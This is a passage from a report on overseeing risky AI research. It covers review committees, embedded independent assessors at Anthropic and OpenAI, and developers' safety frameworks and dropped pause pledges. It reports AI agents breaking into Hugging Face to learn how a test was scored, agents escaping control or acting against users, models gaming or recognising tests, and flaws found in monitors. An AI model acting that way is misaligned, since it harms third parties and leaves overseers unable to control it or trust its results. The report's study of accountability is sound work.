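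The argument from academic freedom is about who may decide which questions are worth asking. A reader who replied to Hurley's article wanted boards to consider later harm, but recalled learning at a meeting that some board staff would regard research supporting gun control as harmful. Other staff would presumably object to research supporting gun rights. If a committee can reject a study because the findings might hurt society, the committee members' politics will affect what scientists learn.

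This objection is strong against a committee that judges research by its effect on society as a whole, but weaker against one that considers only research risk. People who disagree about gun control can still agree that a model should not break into a hospital's computers. Jordan similarly proposes a committee that would answer narrow questions about the harm a project could do and stay out of disputes about the value of AI research in general.

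### Free speech and publication

American law further protects research when the government tries to stop scientists from publishing. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, examine a scheme that would let agencies classify AI research as secret. They conclude that courts would treat this as a prior restraint, an order that blocks speech in advance, and would presume it unconstitutional. The government would have to prove that publication posed a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety. Mark and Scher favour restrictions on dangerous AI, so they have no obvious reason to exaggerate the difficulty.

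The law on software is less settled. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein challenged a rule that required him to get a licence before sharing an encryption program he had written as an academic project. A district court agreed that his code was speech, but the dispute ended before the Supreme Court could rule. Mark and Scher expect the Constitution to protect academic papers on AI, and probably algorithms too, but not model weights. They also think the government could lawfully require companies to get approval before releasing a model.

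A committee has a safer legal position if it controls experiments rather than papers, because an order to keep a model off the internet regulates conduct, while an order to withhold an article regulates speech. The Constitution restrains the government, not private companies, so a developer's own committee can withhold a paper without raising a constitutional issue.

Scientists have sometimes chosen to keep their own work secret. In 1940 physicists led by Leo Szilard began withholding papers that might help Germany build an atomic bomb. One of the withheld papers reported that graphite would work well in a nuclear reactor. German scientists made their own measurements, got the wrong answer and turned to heavy water, of which they never had enough. The physicists had an unusually clear reason for secrecy, whereas AI researchers rarely agree so completely about which results are dangerous or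 who must not see them.

### Safety research that builds flawed models on purpose

Strict review could also block research that makes AI safer. For example, researchers may train a model to deceive so they can test whether a monitor detects it. If they instead waited for a model to become deceptive by itself, they might not recognise it, and by then the model could be doing real work.

The American policy on pathogens would be a poor template for this research. It withholds funding from any project that seeks one of the listed outcomes and could do serious harm, however good the laboratory's containment. Applied to AI, this rule could ban researchers from deliberately creating deceptive models while allowing a company to create one by accident and deploy it. Jordan's design has a milder version of the problem. It sends tests of emergency shut-off mechanisms in mature AI systems to the federal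 committee for advice, so a team that runs these tests could wait longer than one that doesn't.

The Oxford workshop discussed a related technique, in which researchers attack a system with malicious input to make it more robust. According to an ethical analysis mentioned by Kerasidou and colleagues, deliberately corrupting training data might be justified for facial recognition tools but not for medical AI. The workshop took this as a reason to judge each project by the kind of AI and its role in the research. This approach is sensible, but it requires committee members who can tell a contained experiment from a reckless one.

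### Review in proportion to risk, tested on two proposals

The usual reply to these objections is to reserve full review for dangerous projects. NIH's draft policy would let a single member approve some low-risk experiments on the committee's behalf, which the current guidelines forbid. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) describes the aim as removing red tape from low-risk research while covering all biological hazards. Oxford already sends low-risk projects to a smaller group, often the chair and staff. Two hypothetical proposals show how the same idea might work for AI.

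| | A student's project | A safety team's project |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Purpose | Train a small model to read handwriting in old shipping records | Train a copy of a developer's best model to hide faults in software, and see whether the company's monitors notice |
| What the model can reach | One university computer, with no tools and no internet | Software tools and a copy of the company's code, on machines that should be isolated |
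| Worst plausible harm | A historian miscounts barrels of herring | The model escapes, or someone steals or mistakenly uses it |
| Review | A one-page declaration, with no wait | A full committee that includes security specialists |

The student's project should not take up a committee's time. She should declare what the model does and what it connects to, the university should register the project, and she should be able to start work the same day. If she had to wait three months for a meeting, the critics' objection to committees would be justified.

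The safety team's project is harder to judge. A committee might reject it because nobody wants to approve a model built for sabotage. But if the company already uses similar models to write its software, a refusal would leave it relying on monitors that nobody had tested against sabotage. A good committee would probably approve the project with conditions. The team would try a weaker model first. Someone outside the team would check that the machines were isolated, and the company would store the weights separately and delete them by a set date. The team could publish what it learned about the monitors without publishing the training data.

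Proportionate review also saves a lot of time. Suppose a laboratory starts 1,000 projects a year, of which 50 are dangerous. If a full review takes 20 hours of members' time, fully reviewing every project takes 20,000 hours. If the 950 safe projects need only a 15-minute check, the total falls to about 1,240 hours.

The reduction in review work depends on researchers sorting their projects correctly, and the Medicare breach suggests how they could misjudge the risk. An agent researching medical spending sounds about as dangerous as one reading shipping records. The student's project would become much riskier, even on the same subject, if she gave it to a powerful commercial model with internet access and asked it to find missing records. The form should therefore put questions about the model's abilities, connections and missing safeguards before questions about the topic. Researchers should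 have to submit a new declaration whenever one of those changes.

Researchers also have an incentive to describe their work as safe because it saves them trouble. Random audits, like those in the federal policy on pathogens, would help. Checking a quarter of the declarations at two hours each would take the laboratory about 475 more hours, and the total would still be less than a tenth of the time needed to review everything. The audits would have a one-in-four chance of selecting a single false declaration, and about a 68% chance (1 − 0.75<sup>4</sup>) of selecting at least one of four. They would therefore be better at deterring routine evasion than at catching one disastrous experiment.

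Proportionate review addresses most of the complaint about delay and some of the complaint about academic freedom, since most researchers would never meet the committee. But it leaves open who could require an AI developer to have a committee. Stanford and NIH rely mainly on their power to withhold grants, which has little effect on a company that funds its own research. According to the July policy on pathogens, a ban covering privately funded work would need new legislation, but organisations without equivalent oversight may lose access to federal contracts. A similar risk might influence AI developers that sell to the government. Otherwise, unless a law requires a committee, a developer is free to close it, as Google did with its outside AI council in 2019.

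## The case for independent assessors inside companies

Independent assessment is a middle position between self-management and state supervision. Managers still decide which risks to take, but people who do not work for them examine the evidence and publish their conclusions. A developer that would never let a committee block its experiments may still agree to this. Several leading developers accepted some version of it in 2026, on very different terms.

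### Why assessors want to work inside

Outside testers have often seen a model only in its final form, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives two reasons why this is too late, besides the harm a model can do in internal use. Much of the danger depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of the model, and a tester who sees only the finished product learns little about them. A model may also recognise a test and behave better than usual.

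Apollo Research is an interested party because it has since become one of OpenAI's assessors, but its argument fits the Hugging Face break-in well. According to Forlini, an internal research prototype led the attack, so tests of OpenAI's products would have missed it.

Outsiders given access to companies' systems have also found faults. In March 2026 a METR employee spent three weeks testing part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. In October a METR employee and one from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI models, reported a similar result after three weeks at OpenAI. These results suggest that it is better to spend a few weeks of an outsider's time than to learn about a weakness from an accident. They do not prove that the monitors were bad, because a determined tester will usually find something.

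Independent assessors also make it easier for a company to be accountable while keeping some information secret. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company wants to be publicly accountable but cannot publish everything behind its safety decisions, because some of it would help criminals or is commercially sensitive. It therefore shows the material to assessors, who publish their conclusions and as much of the evidence as they can. Readers have to trust the assessor about the rest, so the assessor's independence matters a great deal.

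### What independence consists of

Anthropic wants its assessors to hold no shares in the company and not to depend on it financially or operationally. Those are good rules, but a company can influence an assessor in other ways. Six questions bring most of them out:

- Who chooses the assessor? A company with several to choose from may be tempted by the gentlest.
- Who pays? An assessor that lives on a company's fees puts its income at risk whenever it criticises the company.
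- What may the assessor see? If managers select the documents, the conclusions can only be as good as the selection.
- Who sets the scope? A company can answer every question honestly and still keep the awkward ones off the list.
- Who can edit or delay the report? A finding that appears after the risky work has ended cannot change how anyone does it.
- Who can end the arrangement? An assessor who fears losing access may soften a criticism before anyone asks.

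A good answer to one question does not make up for a bad answer to another. Suppose the assessor in the week-long hacking test described earlier could read every log but had agreed to study only the model's behaviour. She could reconstruct each step the model took but would have nothing to report about the manager who dismissed an alert.

### Four arrangements compared

METR took part in all four arrangements in the table. In May 2026 it published its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, on whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could escape their developers' control. In August it published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), a 91-page inquiry with Redwood into the Hugging Face break-in.

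Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had started giving a METR team "employee-like access". Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that the company cannot veto what the six-person team publishes, but EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that it can require the removal of some sensitive findings.

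A month later, OpenAI named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as its assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Transluce is a nonprofit research laboratory, and Goodfire is a company that studies the inner workings of AI models. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest account of OpenAI's terms.

| | Hugging Face inquiry | Four-company report | METR at Anthropic | OpenAI's four assessors |
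| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who chose the assessor? | OpenAI | METR ran the exercise and each company agreed to join | Anthropic | OpenAI, which also approves Transluce's individual staff |
| Who pays? | METR took no fee, but used about $400,000 of free credits for running OpenAI's models | METR, from donations; companies gave access to models | METR, from donations; Anthropic provides equipment and workspace | Transluce takes no fee; OpenAI covers its computing and workspace |
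| What may the assessor see? | About 1,300 transcripts, the agents' messages, and staff who could answer questions | Each company's most capable internal models, and private information on their use and monitoring | Internal tools and systems, much as an employee would | Selected models, records and staff; OpenAI decides on requests for more |
| Who sets the scope? | OpenAI set the dates and left out its own response | METR designed the process, with concessions to keep companies in | Anthropic's pledge covers safety practices, incidents and training; METR's November study covered research speed | OpenAI and each assessor agree an area; METR sets its own priorities within one training run |
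| Who can edit or delay the report? | OpenAI could remove non-public information | Companies could remove non-public information, and saw a draft a week early | Anthropic can remove some information; METR can disclose that it did | OpenAI can ask for cuts and delays |
| Who can end the arrangement? | OpenAI, which controlled each visit | Any company could leave without the public knowing | Anthropic | The pilots end after a fixed time, and OpenAI decides whether to offer more |

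None of the four lets a company veto the report outright, which is an improvement on some earlier practice. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published summary. The improvement has been uneven, since the four-company report had appeared a month earlier without such approval.

The main weakness of the Hugging Face inquiry was its scope. OpenAI set the period as 26 June to 13 July, but nearly all the transcripts that METR and Redwood reviewed dated from 7 July or later. The inquiry also excluded OpenAI's own investigation, its planned repairs and the earlier incidents during training. As a result, the investigators could establish that about 700 agents had joined the attack, mainly to learn how OpenAI's test was scored, but not who let the tests continue after the June alert or who restarted them on 7 July.

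The Decoder reported that METR had already called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents. These would first establish which models took part, under what conditions, and which safeguards were active. The decisions of the people in charge are also a cause, and in this case OpenAI was left to explain those itself.

OpenAI had originally planned a single two-day visit at the end of July. After the investigators questioned how it had put the data together, and later pointed out that the data were incomplete, OpenAI invited them back twice and supplied more. METR also disclosed that its staff knew a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators, and that this had affected their judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction. They stood by their substantive conclusions.

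METR made similar compromises to get four competitors into one report. Each company could withdraw silently until it had approved the use of its private information. METR sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. It wrote that the pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability".

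In return, METR learned things that outsiders could hardly have learned from published documents. It concluded that agents inside these companies could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment" (a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission), but could not have made it highly resistant to the companies' countermeasures. The report also documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder. The public did not learn how the four companies compared, which is probably what a regulator or a customer would most want to know.

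### How far OpenAI's terms go

OpenAI's November agreements disappointed many safety researchers. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that they think the programme falls far short of the "employee level" access Sam Altman had promised. Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to an employee's. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of assessors and OpenAI's decision to invite them voluntarily, but concluded that the company had not kept Altman's promise.

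Under its agreement with OpenAI, Transluce's staff can examine a handful of models for six weeks from early December, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. But they may publish results only about released models. That restriction is especially awkward for anyone concerned with research risk, because the public can already test released models to some extent but has much less chance of getting results about internal ones independently.

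Apollo Research, which will have six people at OpenAI for four months, also cannot publish what staff tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently, according to a statement that Mowshowitz quotes. This protects OpenAI from rumours and honest mistakes, but it also means that if an employee contradicts the official account, Apollo may never be able to publish what they said.

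Other terms make these restrictions easier to see, so readers of the reports should at least be able to tell what the assessor could not examine. OpenAI may not ask Apollo to cut a finding simply because it is unfavourable, and if OpenAI refuses to confirm something an employee said, Apollo can report the refusal. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls such permissions "meta-transparency" rights and treats them as essential. Transluce will likewise publish which requests for access OpenAI declined.

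Goodfire's agreement with OpenAI is less like an assessment. OpenAI describes its own researchers as the main audience for Goodfire's findings, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks much like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but Goodfire is a poor choice to vouch publicly for a client that reportedly wanted to buy it.

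### METR's study of research speed at Anthropic

In November 2026 METR published the best example so far of what deep access can achieve. It wanted to know whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The loss of control that Stix and colleagues describe would begin with such a speedup.

*Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that between mid-August and late October Anthropic gave METR internal data, and that METR also interviewed employees. METR estimated in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. The assessors thought that most of the speedup probably came from AI's help with the research.

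*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the estimate as the judgement of most of the METR staff who worked on the study, so it is closer to an expert panel's opinion than to a measurement. METR acknowledged that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's researchers were also very uncertain.

METR also reviewed Anthropic's public risk report from August, and had read the private version too. In the public report, Anthropic acknowledged a considerable speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, according to Brinsa, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but conceded that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of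 1.97.

"Not yet 2" was accurate for a figure of 1.97, but most readers would imagine a company some way short of 2, and METR suggested that "roughly two" would have told them more. Nobody who had only the public version could have made this criticism. The company had published a true statement that left out its own doubts. That is an ordinary problem, which makes it a better argument for access than any dramatic discovery would be.

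METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that Anthropic's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but concluded that they had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. The two judgements are compatible, since an early warning is supposed to come while the risk is still low.

In March, METR (2026) found that Anthropic had mostly represented the evidence clearly in a report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might commit sabotage. In May, METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about the use of its models, and METR objected to the sample size, how the company framed the questions, and the difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers to such surveys.

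The November study also showed the main drawback of the arrangement. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to withhold confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still state its main conclusions freely. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, although it found some of the removed material hard to describe without giving it away.

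Anthropic's reason for the cuts is serious. A detailed account of how AI speeds up research could help competitors do the same, which would spread the risk that METR was studying. Anthropic would also lose a commercial advantage, and an outsider cannot tell which consideration mattered more for any particular cut. Someone who thinks METR's estimate is too high or too low has very little evidence to argue from.

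### A plan for auditing developers

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposed a more systematic version of this work in January. In a frontier AI audit, an outside auditor would rigorously verify a developer's claims about safety and security and evaluate its systems and practices against relevant standards. The auditor would need deep but secure access to private information, and would examine internal use, information security and how managers make safety decisions.

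The plan has four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which tell readers how much confidence an audit deserves:

- AAL-1 matches the best practice of early 2026. The auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and can speak mainly about a particular system. Brundage and colleagues recommend it as the baseline for frontier AI.
- AAL-2 requires more private information, less reliance on the company's statements and a broader look at the company as a whole. They recommend it as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.
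- AAL-3 and AAL-4 would leave less and less to trust. At AAL-4 an auditor could rule out any significant deception by the company. Neither level is feasible yet, for technical and organisational reasons.

METR's access during its autumn work at Anthropic seems closer to AAL-2 than to AAL-1, but the November study addressed a narrow question and was not an audit of the whole company. Even a full AAL-2 audit could not rule out that managers had misled the auditor.

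A useful feature of the plan is that findings would expire when the assumptions behind them stopped being true. The auditor would list those assumptions with each conclusion. For example, an auditor might find that a developer's hacking tests were safe because the contractor's machines had no internet access. If the contractor connected them to the internet the following week, that finding would lapse. Brundage and colleagues propose occasional deep reviews of slow-changing matters such as governance, automatic monitoring of fast-changing ones, and a further review after any serious incident.

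Under the plan, the company would also no longer decide some of the six questions about independence. Auditors would have to disclose financial relationships, and people would have to wait before moving between a developer and an auditor. Standard terms would make it harder for a company to shop for a friendly auditor. The full report would go to the board, the executives and sometimes a regulator, even if the public saw only a summary. A separate body would oversee the auditors and could withdraw their accreditation, much as an American board already supervises the firms that audit public companies.

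A few of these safeguards were in place in late 2026. OpenAI's protocols provide for conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, and Transluce will describe its working conditions according to a standard published by the AI Evaluator Forum. But each developer still negotiates its own terms. The proposal's many contributors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce. These organizations would probably get more work under the plan, but also more supervision.

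In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, doubts that anyone is ready to audit the most serious risks. Cotra points out that companies do not make standardised safety claims that an auditor could cleanly verify or refute, and that researchers have no settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. A model may do well on a test because its training taught it to game the test. Cotra therefore argues that the evidence itself has to be public, so that people outside the company can help develop the standards that an auditor would one day apply.

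Brundage and colleagues think publication is not enough, because many details are rightly confidential and need an expert to interpret them. The two positions conflict more on some questions than on others. An auditor can already establish facts such as whether the monitors were on, who approved a test and how many people could access the weights. An assessor's private opinion deserves much less weight on whether a model is secretly scheming, which is a scientific question.

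### Access that the company can withdraw

Some critics think such assessors provide no real check. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is not one, because it is too close to Anthropic, has too few staff and has no authority that Anthropic could not revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with similar ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

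METR avoids one conflict of interest by refusing payment from the companies it assesses. In August it announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, so it does not need their fees, but it still needs access to their models, data and staff. A reader commenting on the summary of the *Frontier Risk Report* observed that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation. METR's admissions about unflattering claims and judgement calls are evidence that this dependence affects its work, at least slightly.

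Yet Anthropic did not shut METR out after the critical review in May. By the autumn METR had much deeper access, which it used to criticise the next report. A company that has publicly promised access would also be embarrassed to withdraw it after a bad review. The risk of embarrassment is a weaker deterrent against quieter methods, such as approving fewer requests or offering a narrower scope next time. Publishing every refusal, as Transluce intends to do, makes those methods easier to notice.

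### Too few assessors

METR's prominence is a problem because anything it overlooks will be missing from several companies' assessments. Between March and November 2026 it published at least eleven assessments of developers' models or practices, seven of them about Anthropic. Assessors also need to understand the most advanced models, and many of the people who do work at AI companies or have friends who do. Hiring for expertise can therefore make the problem of social ties worse.

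The Hugging Face inquiry shows how little time assessors can have to examine the evidence. Three people spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 very long transcripts to examine. To read them all in that time, each person would have had to read about 72 a day. They handed much of the analysis to AI agents, which METR described as often unreliable.

Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and has held early talks with Hugging Face. Its other assessors get less access than METR and narrower rights to publish. Hugging Face's head of policy, Irene Solaiman, has argued that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, according to EconoTimes. Repeatable tests would help with the shortage, because a less experienced assessor could run them and a second assessor could check the results.

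More assessors would bring more security risk. In 2026 attackers stole a key that gave METR access to public models, and later probed its systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. But an organisation that has studied several developers' best models is an attractive target, and a theft from it could harm all of those developers. Brundage and colleagues suggest limiting the most sensitive material to a few members of the audit team, who would study it on the company's premises.

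### Informing without compelling

In September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that every leading developer should take in outside assessors, and he compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks. Gyges objects to the comparison because METR has no power over Anthropic. METR could write that Anthropic had plausibly crossed an early-warning threshold, but it could not require the company to act.

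An assessor is a poor forum by Bovens's definition, but it can be very useful to a better one. Investors could read METR's study just before Anthropic's planned initial public offering. Brundage and colleagues want governments to require audits when they buy AI for sensitive uses, and want insurers to help pay for checks on the quality of audits. A developer with a bad report might then lose a contract. However, these pressures work slowly, and they work best when a company needs customers for the model, which it doesn't if it keeps the model for its own research.

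An assessor has the least power while the dangerous work is still going on. Suppose she notices on the second day of the hacking test that nobody has switched on the monitors. She can tell the research lead, who can carry on without them until the end of the week. By the time her report has been redacted, the test will be long over.

OpenAI's agreement with Transluce gives an assessor's findings some force. The complete, unredacted report will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, whose directors can overrule managers. Transluce can also take disputes about access or redactions directly to the committee. But the terms Transluce has published do not require the committee to act on the findings, or to explain why if it does not.

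## Whether self-regulation works without outside sanctions

Without outside sanctions, a company's directors can ignore a damning report from an assessor. The main factual disagreement between the two sides is over how well companies behave when nobody can compel them. Defenders of private management expect developers to keep their promises because accidents are costly and a good reputation is valuable. Critics expect developers to break promises that become expensive to keep. Anthropic published the first safety framework only in September 2023, so most of the evidence on AI developers concerns their written commitments. Chemical, nuclear and aircraft companies have policed themselves for much longer, and investigators have been able to compare their promises with their records of pollution, shutdowns and crashes.

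### Scores for twelve safety frameworks

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, first published in December 2025, is a detailed study of what developers have promised. Researchers at SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management, scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. Scores on each criterion ranged from 0% for a practice the company never mentioned to 100% for an exemplary one. Saying the company "may" do something earned less than saying it "will".

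Anthropic came first with 34%, just ahead of OpenAI with 33%, and Cohere came last with 8%. The median was 18%. The scores are low partly because the researchers deliberately chose a standard well above the industry's current practice, so comparing the companies with one another is more informative. A developer that copied the best existing promise on every criterion would have scored 54%, three times the median. The gap was widest in governance, where copying would have earned 75% and the median was 20%. The median score for appointing a senior risk officer was zero, though any company can do that without solving an open technical problem such as how to calculate the chance that a model escapes.

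The researchers found board-level oversight of risk only at OpenAI, Naver and Anthropic. Anthropic's board received reports on models' capabilities and safeguards but had no designated risk committee. None of the twelve frameworks included a commitment to let outside evaluators write their reports without interference. Anthropic and OpenAI have since given some assessors part of that freedom, which suggests that companies had held back more because they were unwilling than because it was infeasible.

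SaferAI's scores measure only documentation, and a company may do more or less than it promises. SaferAI gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 21%, whereas AI Lab Watch, a rival scorecard that also counted other evidence, gave them 20% and 5%. xAI promised in its framework to share evaluation results, but it released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report them. SaferAI also had a stake in one of the results, since it had helped third-placed G42 write its framework.

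Companies' revisions to their safety frameworks are evidence of how firmly their promises bind them. xAI's draft framework set specific limits on dangerous capabilities. Grok 4, released in July 2025, exceeded the draft's limits on hacking, and the final framework, published in August, left the limits out. The final version also replaced a commitment to have outsiders test xAI's safeguards with a statement that the company "may" give them information. Google DeepMind made some of its danger thresholds vaguer and began to allow decisions to depend on how much risk a model adds beyond what competitors' models already pose. Neither company clearly explained these changes. They may have found the earlier wording unworkable, but outsiders cannot tell whether that was the reason or the companies were loosening rules that had become inconvenient.

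California can now fine a developer up to $1 million each time the developer violates its own framework. Breaking a published promise can therefore lead to a fine as well as harm the company's reputation, but this also gives the company's lawyers a reason to write "may" instead of "will" in the framework.

### Grades from the AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades companies on more than their promises. For the summer edition, seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence gathered up to 3 June. The evidence included test results, research papers, news reports, lawsuits and a survey that five of the companies answered. Anthropic had the highest average, 2.66 on the American scale where an A is worth 4, followed by OpenAI with 2.28 and Google DeepMind with 2.01. xAI, DeepSeek and the French company Mistral failed.

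Some of the low grades reflect a company's conduct, while others reflect a lack of disclosure. The reviewers thought Meta had a reasonable whistleblowing policy, but they marked the company down for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and suppressing dissent in other ways. DeepSeek and Mistral had published no safety framework, which leaves open what they do in private.

The grades also depend heavily on judgement. Each reviewer decided how much weight to give the indicators, and the institute published only the averages. It could not verify what companies said about themselves. One indicator measures a company's position on policy rather than how carefully it runs its laboratory, since it gives credit for endorsing a 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it would be safe.

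The July incidents exposed a limit of the index, which was built mostly from public evidence and could not show whether a contractor's test machines were connected to the internet. Its reviewers had just ranked Anthropic and OpenAI first and second, and judged OpenAI the strongest at risk assessment. Within weeks, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face during a risk assessment, and Anthropic had found three intrusions of its own. This does not mean the lowest-ranked companies are safer, since a company could have no intrusions to report because it runs few hacking tests or never searches its records.

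### What developers say about internal use

Outsiders rely mainly on companies' own answers for information about internal use. An earlier survey by the Future of Life Institute asked developers three questions about it. One company said it had no formal risk-management requirements for using models internally. Another said it took the same care as for a public release. OpenAI said that outside safety tests had finished only after many of its teams were already using the model. It also said that its framework required extra protections during development only for models at or near its "Critical" capability level, and that it had no models at that level.

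The answer admitting that there were no formal requirements is probably the most reliable, because the company had nothing to gain by giving it. It is evidence of poor practice, at least at that company and time. The claim to take equal care with internal use needs checking.

In the 2026 survey, OpenAI again said that outside tests came after broad internal use, but it was more worried about the risks. It told the Future of Life Institute that a model good at hacking might be able to copy itself out of the company or sabotage research. It described a monitoring system that reviewed the complete conversations of its coding agents and covered "all standard internal coding agent deployments". But nobody had switched on such monitoring for the hacking evaluations behind the July break-in. The survey answer may have been accurate, since a hacking evaluation is not a standard deployment, but anyone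 who relied on it would have wrongly assumed that the most important work was monitored.

Google DeepMind said it had fully implemented its framework, while another company said implementation was still in progress. One developer had no written policy of telling any outside authority if a model exceeded the company's own limit on unacceptable risk.

GovAI researchers Alan Chan and Sam Manning spoke at a briefing for reporters in Washington on 29 September 2026. Chan said that models inside companies had often not gone through much safety testing, and that running them with "cyber safeguards off" was "potentially a factor" in recent incidents. According to Gioino, Chan did not point to a specific case.

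News coverage linked the claim to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, which they had published the day before. In that paper, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) examined whether AI systems that do AI research could compress years of progress into months or less. They did not measure safeguards. They cite Anthropic's figures, which put the share of its research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision at 1% in March and 26% in August. They call companies' reporting of such figures "incomplete and uneven" and suggest that governments consider making it compulsory. This suggestion comes partly from some of the people best placed to defend voluntary reporting, since OpenAI's chief scientist and one of Anthropic's founders are among the authors.

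The claim made at the briefing is therefore an informed opinion, confirmed in a few cases. Gioino points to Anthropic's tests as well as OpenAI's. In Anthropic's tests, models were running without the monitoring that the company uses on public versions. In late September OpenAI disclosed another escape and paused training for the second time in three months. The repairs it made after July had not prevented another failure, although the company did stop work when it found one.

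### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's first *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in 2023, contained the best-known voluntary promise in the field. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, under which the policy "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the company's models became dangerous faster than it could build protections. Anthropic dropped the commitment in version 3.0, issued on 24 February 2026.

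GovAI attributes two reasons to the company. The first is its worry about pausing while less careful competitors carry on. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports an executive's remark that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The second is that if the company must halt its main work when it finds that a model has crossed a danger threshold, everyone involved has an incentive to conclude that the model has not quite crossed it. A strict promise can corrupt the measurements it depends on. This is a serious point, but it could equally support keeping the promise and having an outsider take the measurements.

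Many people who had followed the policy closely thought Anthropic had broken its word. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that some of them now considered developers' safety commitments worthless. Many expected Anthropic to make some effort, but nothing that would interfere much with its business plans.

Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, defended the change in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He pointed out that the company had always been able to revise the policy and had warned that it might drop important commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. Anthropic had indeed written in the previous version, as SaferAI's researchers noted, that it might lower its required safeguards if a competitor without equivalent protections had already built something as dangerous. But few readers of a promise to pause would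 have expected the exception to cancel the promise. Commenters on the post on the forum LessWrong were still arguing over whether such pledges had ever meant that a company would stop even if its competitors did not.

Whether Anthropic broke a promise or used a way out it had announced in advance, it could change the terms by itself, and the penalty was real but limited embarrassment. Reviewers for the *AI Safety Index* complained that the retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board", but still gave Anthropic's framework the highest grade of the nine, a B−. They also judged that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or abandoned their own commitments to pause.

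Anthropic explained its changes at length, which SaferAI's researchers contrast with the unexplained changes at xAI and Google DeepMind. Anthropic also added new duties in version 3.0, including regular risk reports and rules for outside review of them. So far, the company has been more willing to commit to disclosure than to stopping, as one would expect if companies are best at keeping voluntary promises that demand little of them.

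By mid-2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both supported having the option to slow or pause development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive said he would support a pause too. According to the Future of Life Institute, each wanted several well-resourced companies, in countries including the United States and China, to stop together on terms everyone could verify. None offered to stop first. If developers are right that no company can realistically stop alone, the natural remedy is industry-wide rules.

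### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

The American chemical industry wrote rules for itself after the 1984 disaster at Bhopal in India, where gas from a pesticide plant killed thousands of people. At the end of the decade its trade association launched Responsible Care, with codes on pollution, plant safety, transport and other matters. Companies had to accept the codes to remain members, but in its early years the programme did not require outside audits or set explicit penalties for ignoring the codes.

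Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the results in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), using a federal register in which factories must report their releases of toxic chemicals. They weighted each release from 1987 to 1996 by its toxicity and compared companies' emissions with those expected from plants of the same size in the same line of business. Dirtier companies were more likely to be members. After the programme began, members improved no faster than non-members, and King and Lenox found evidence that they improved more slowly.

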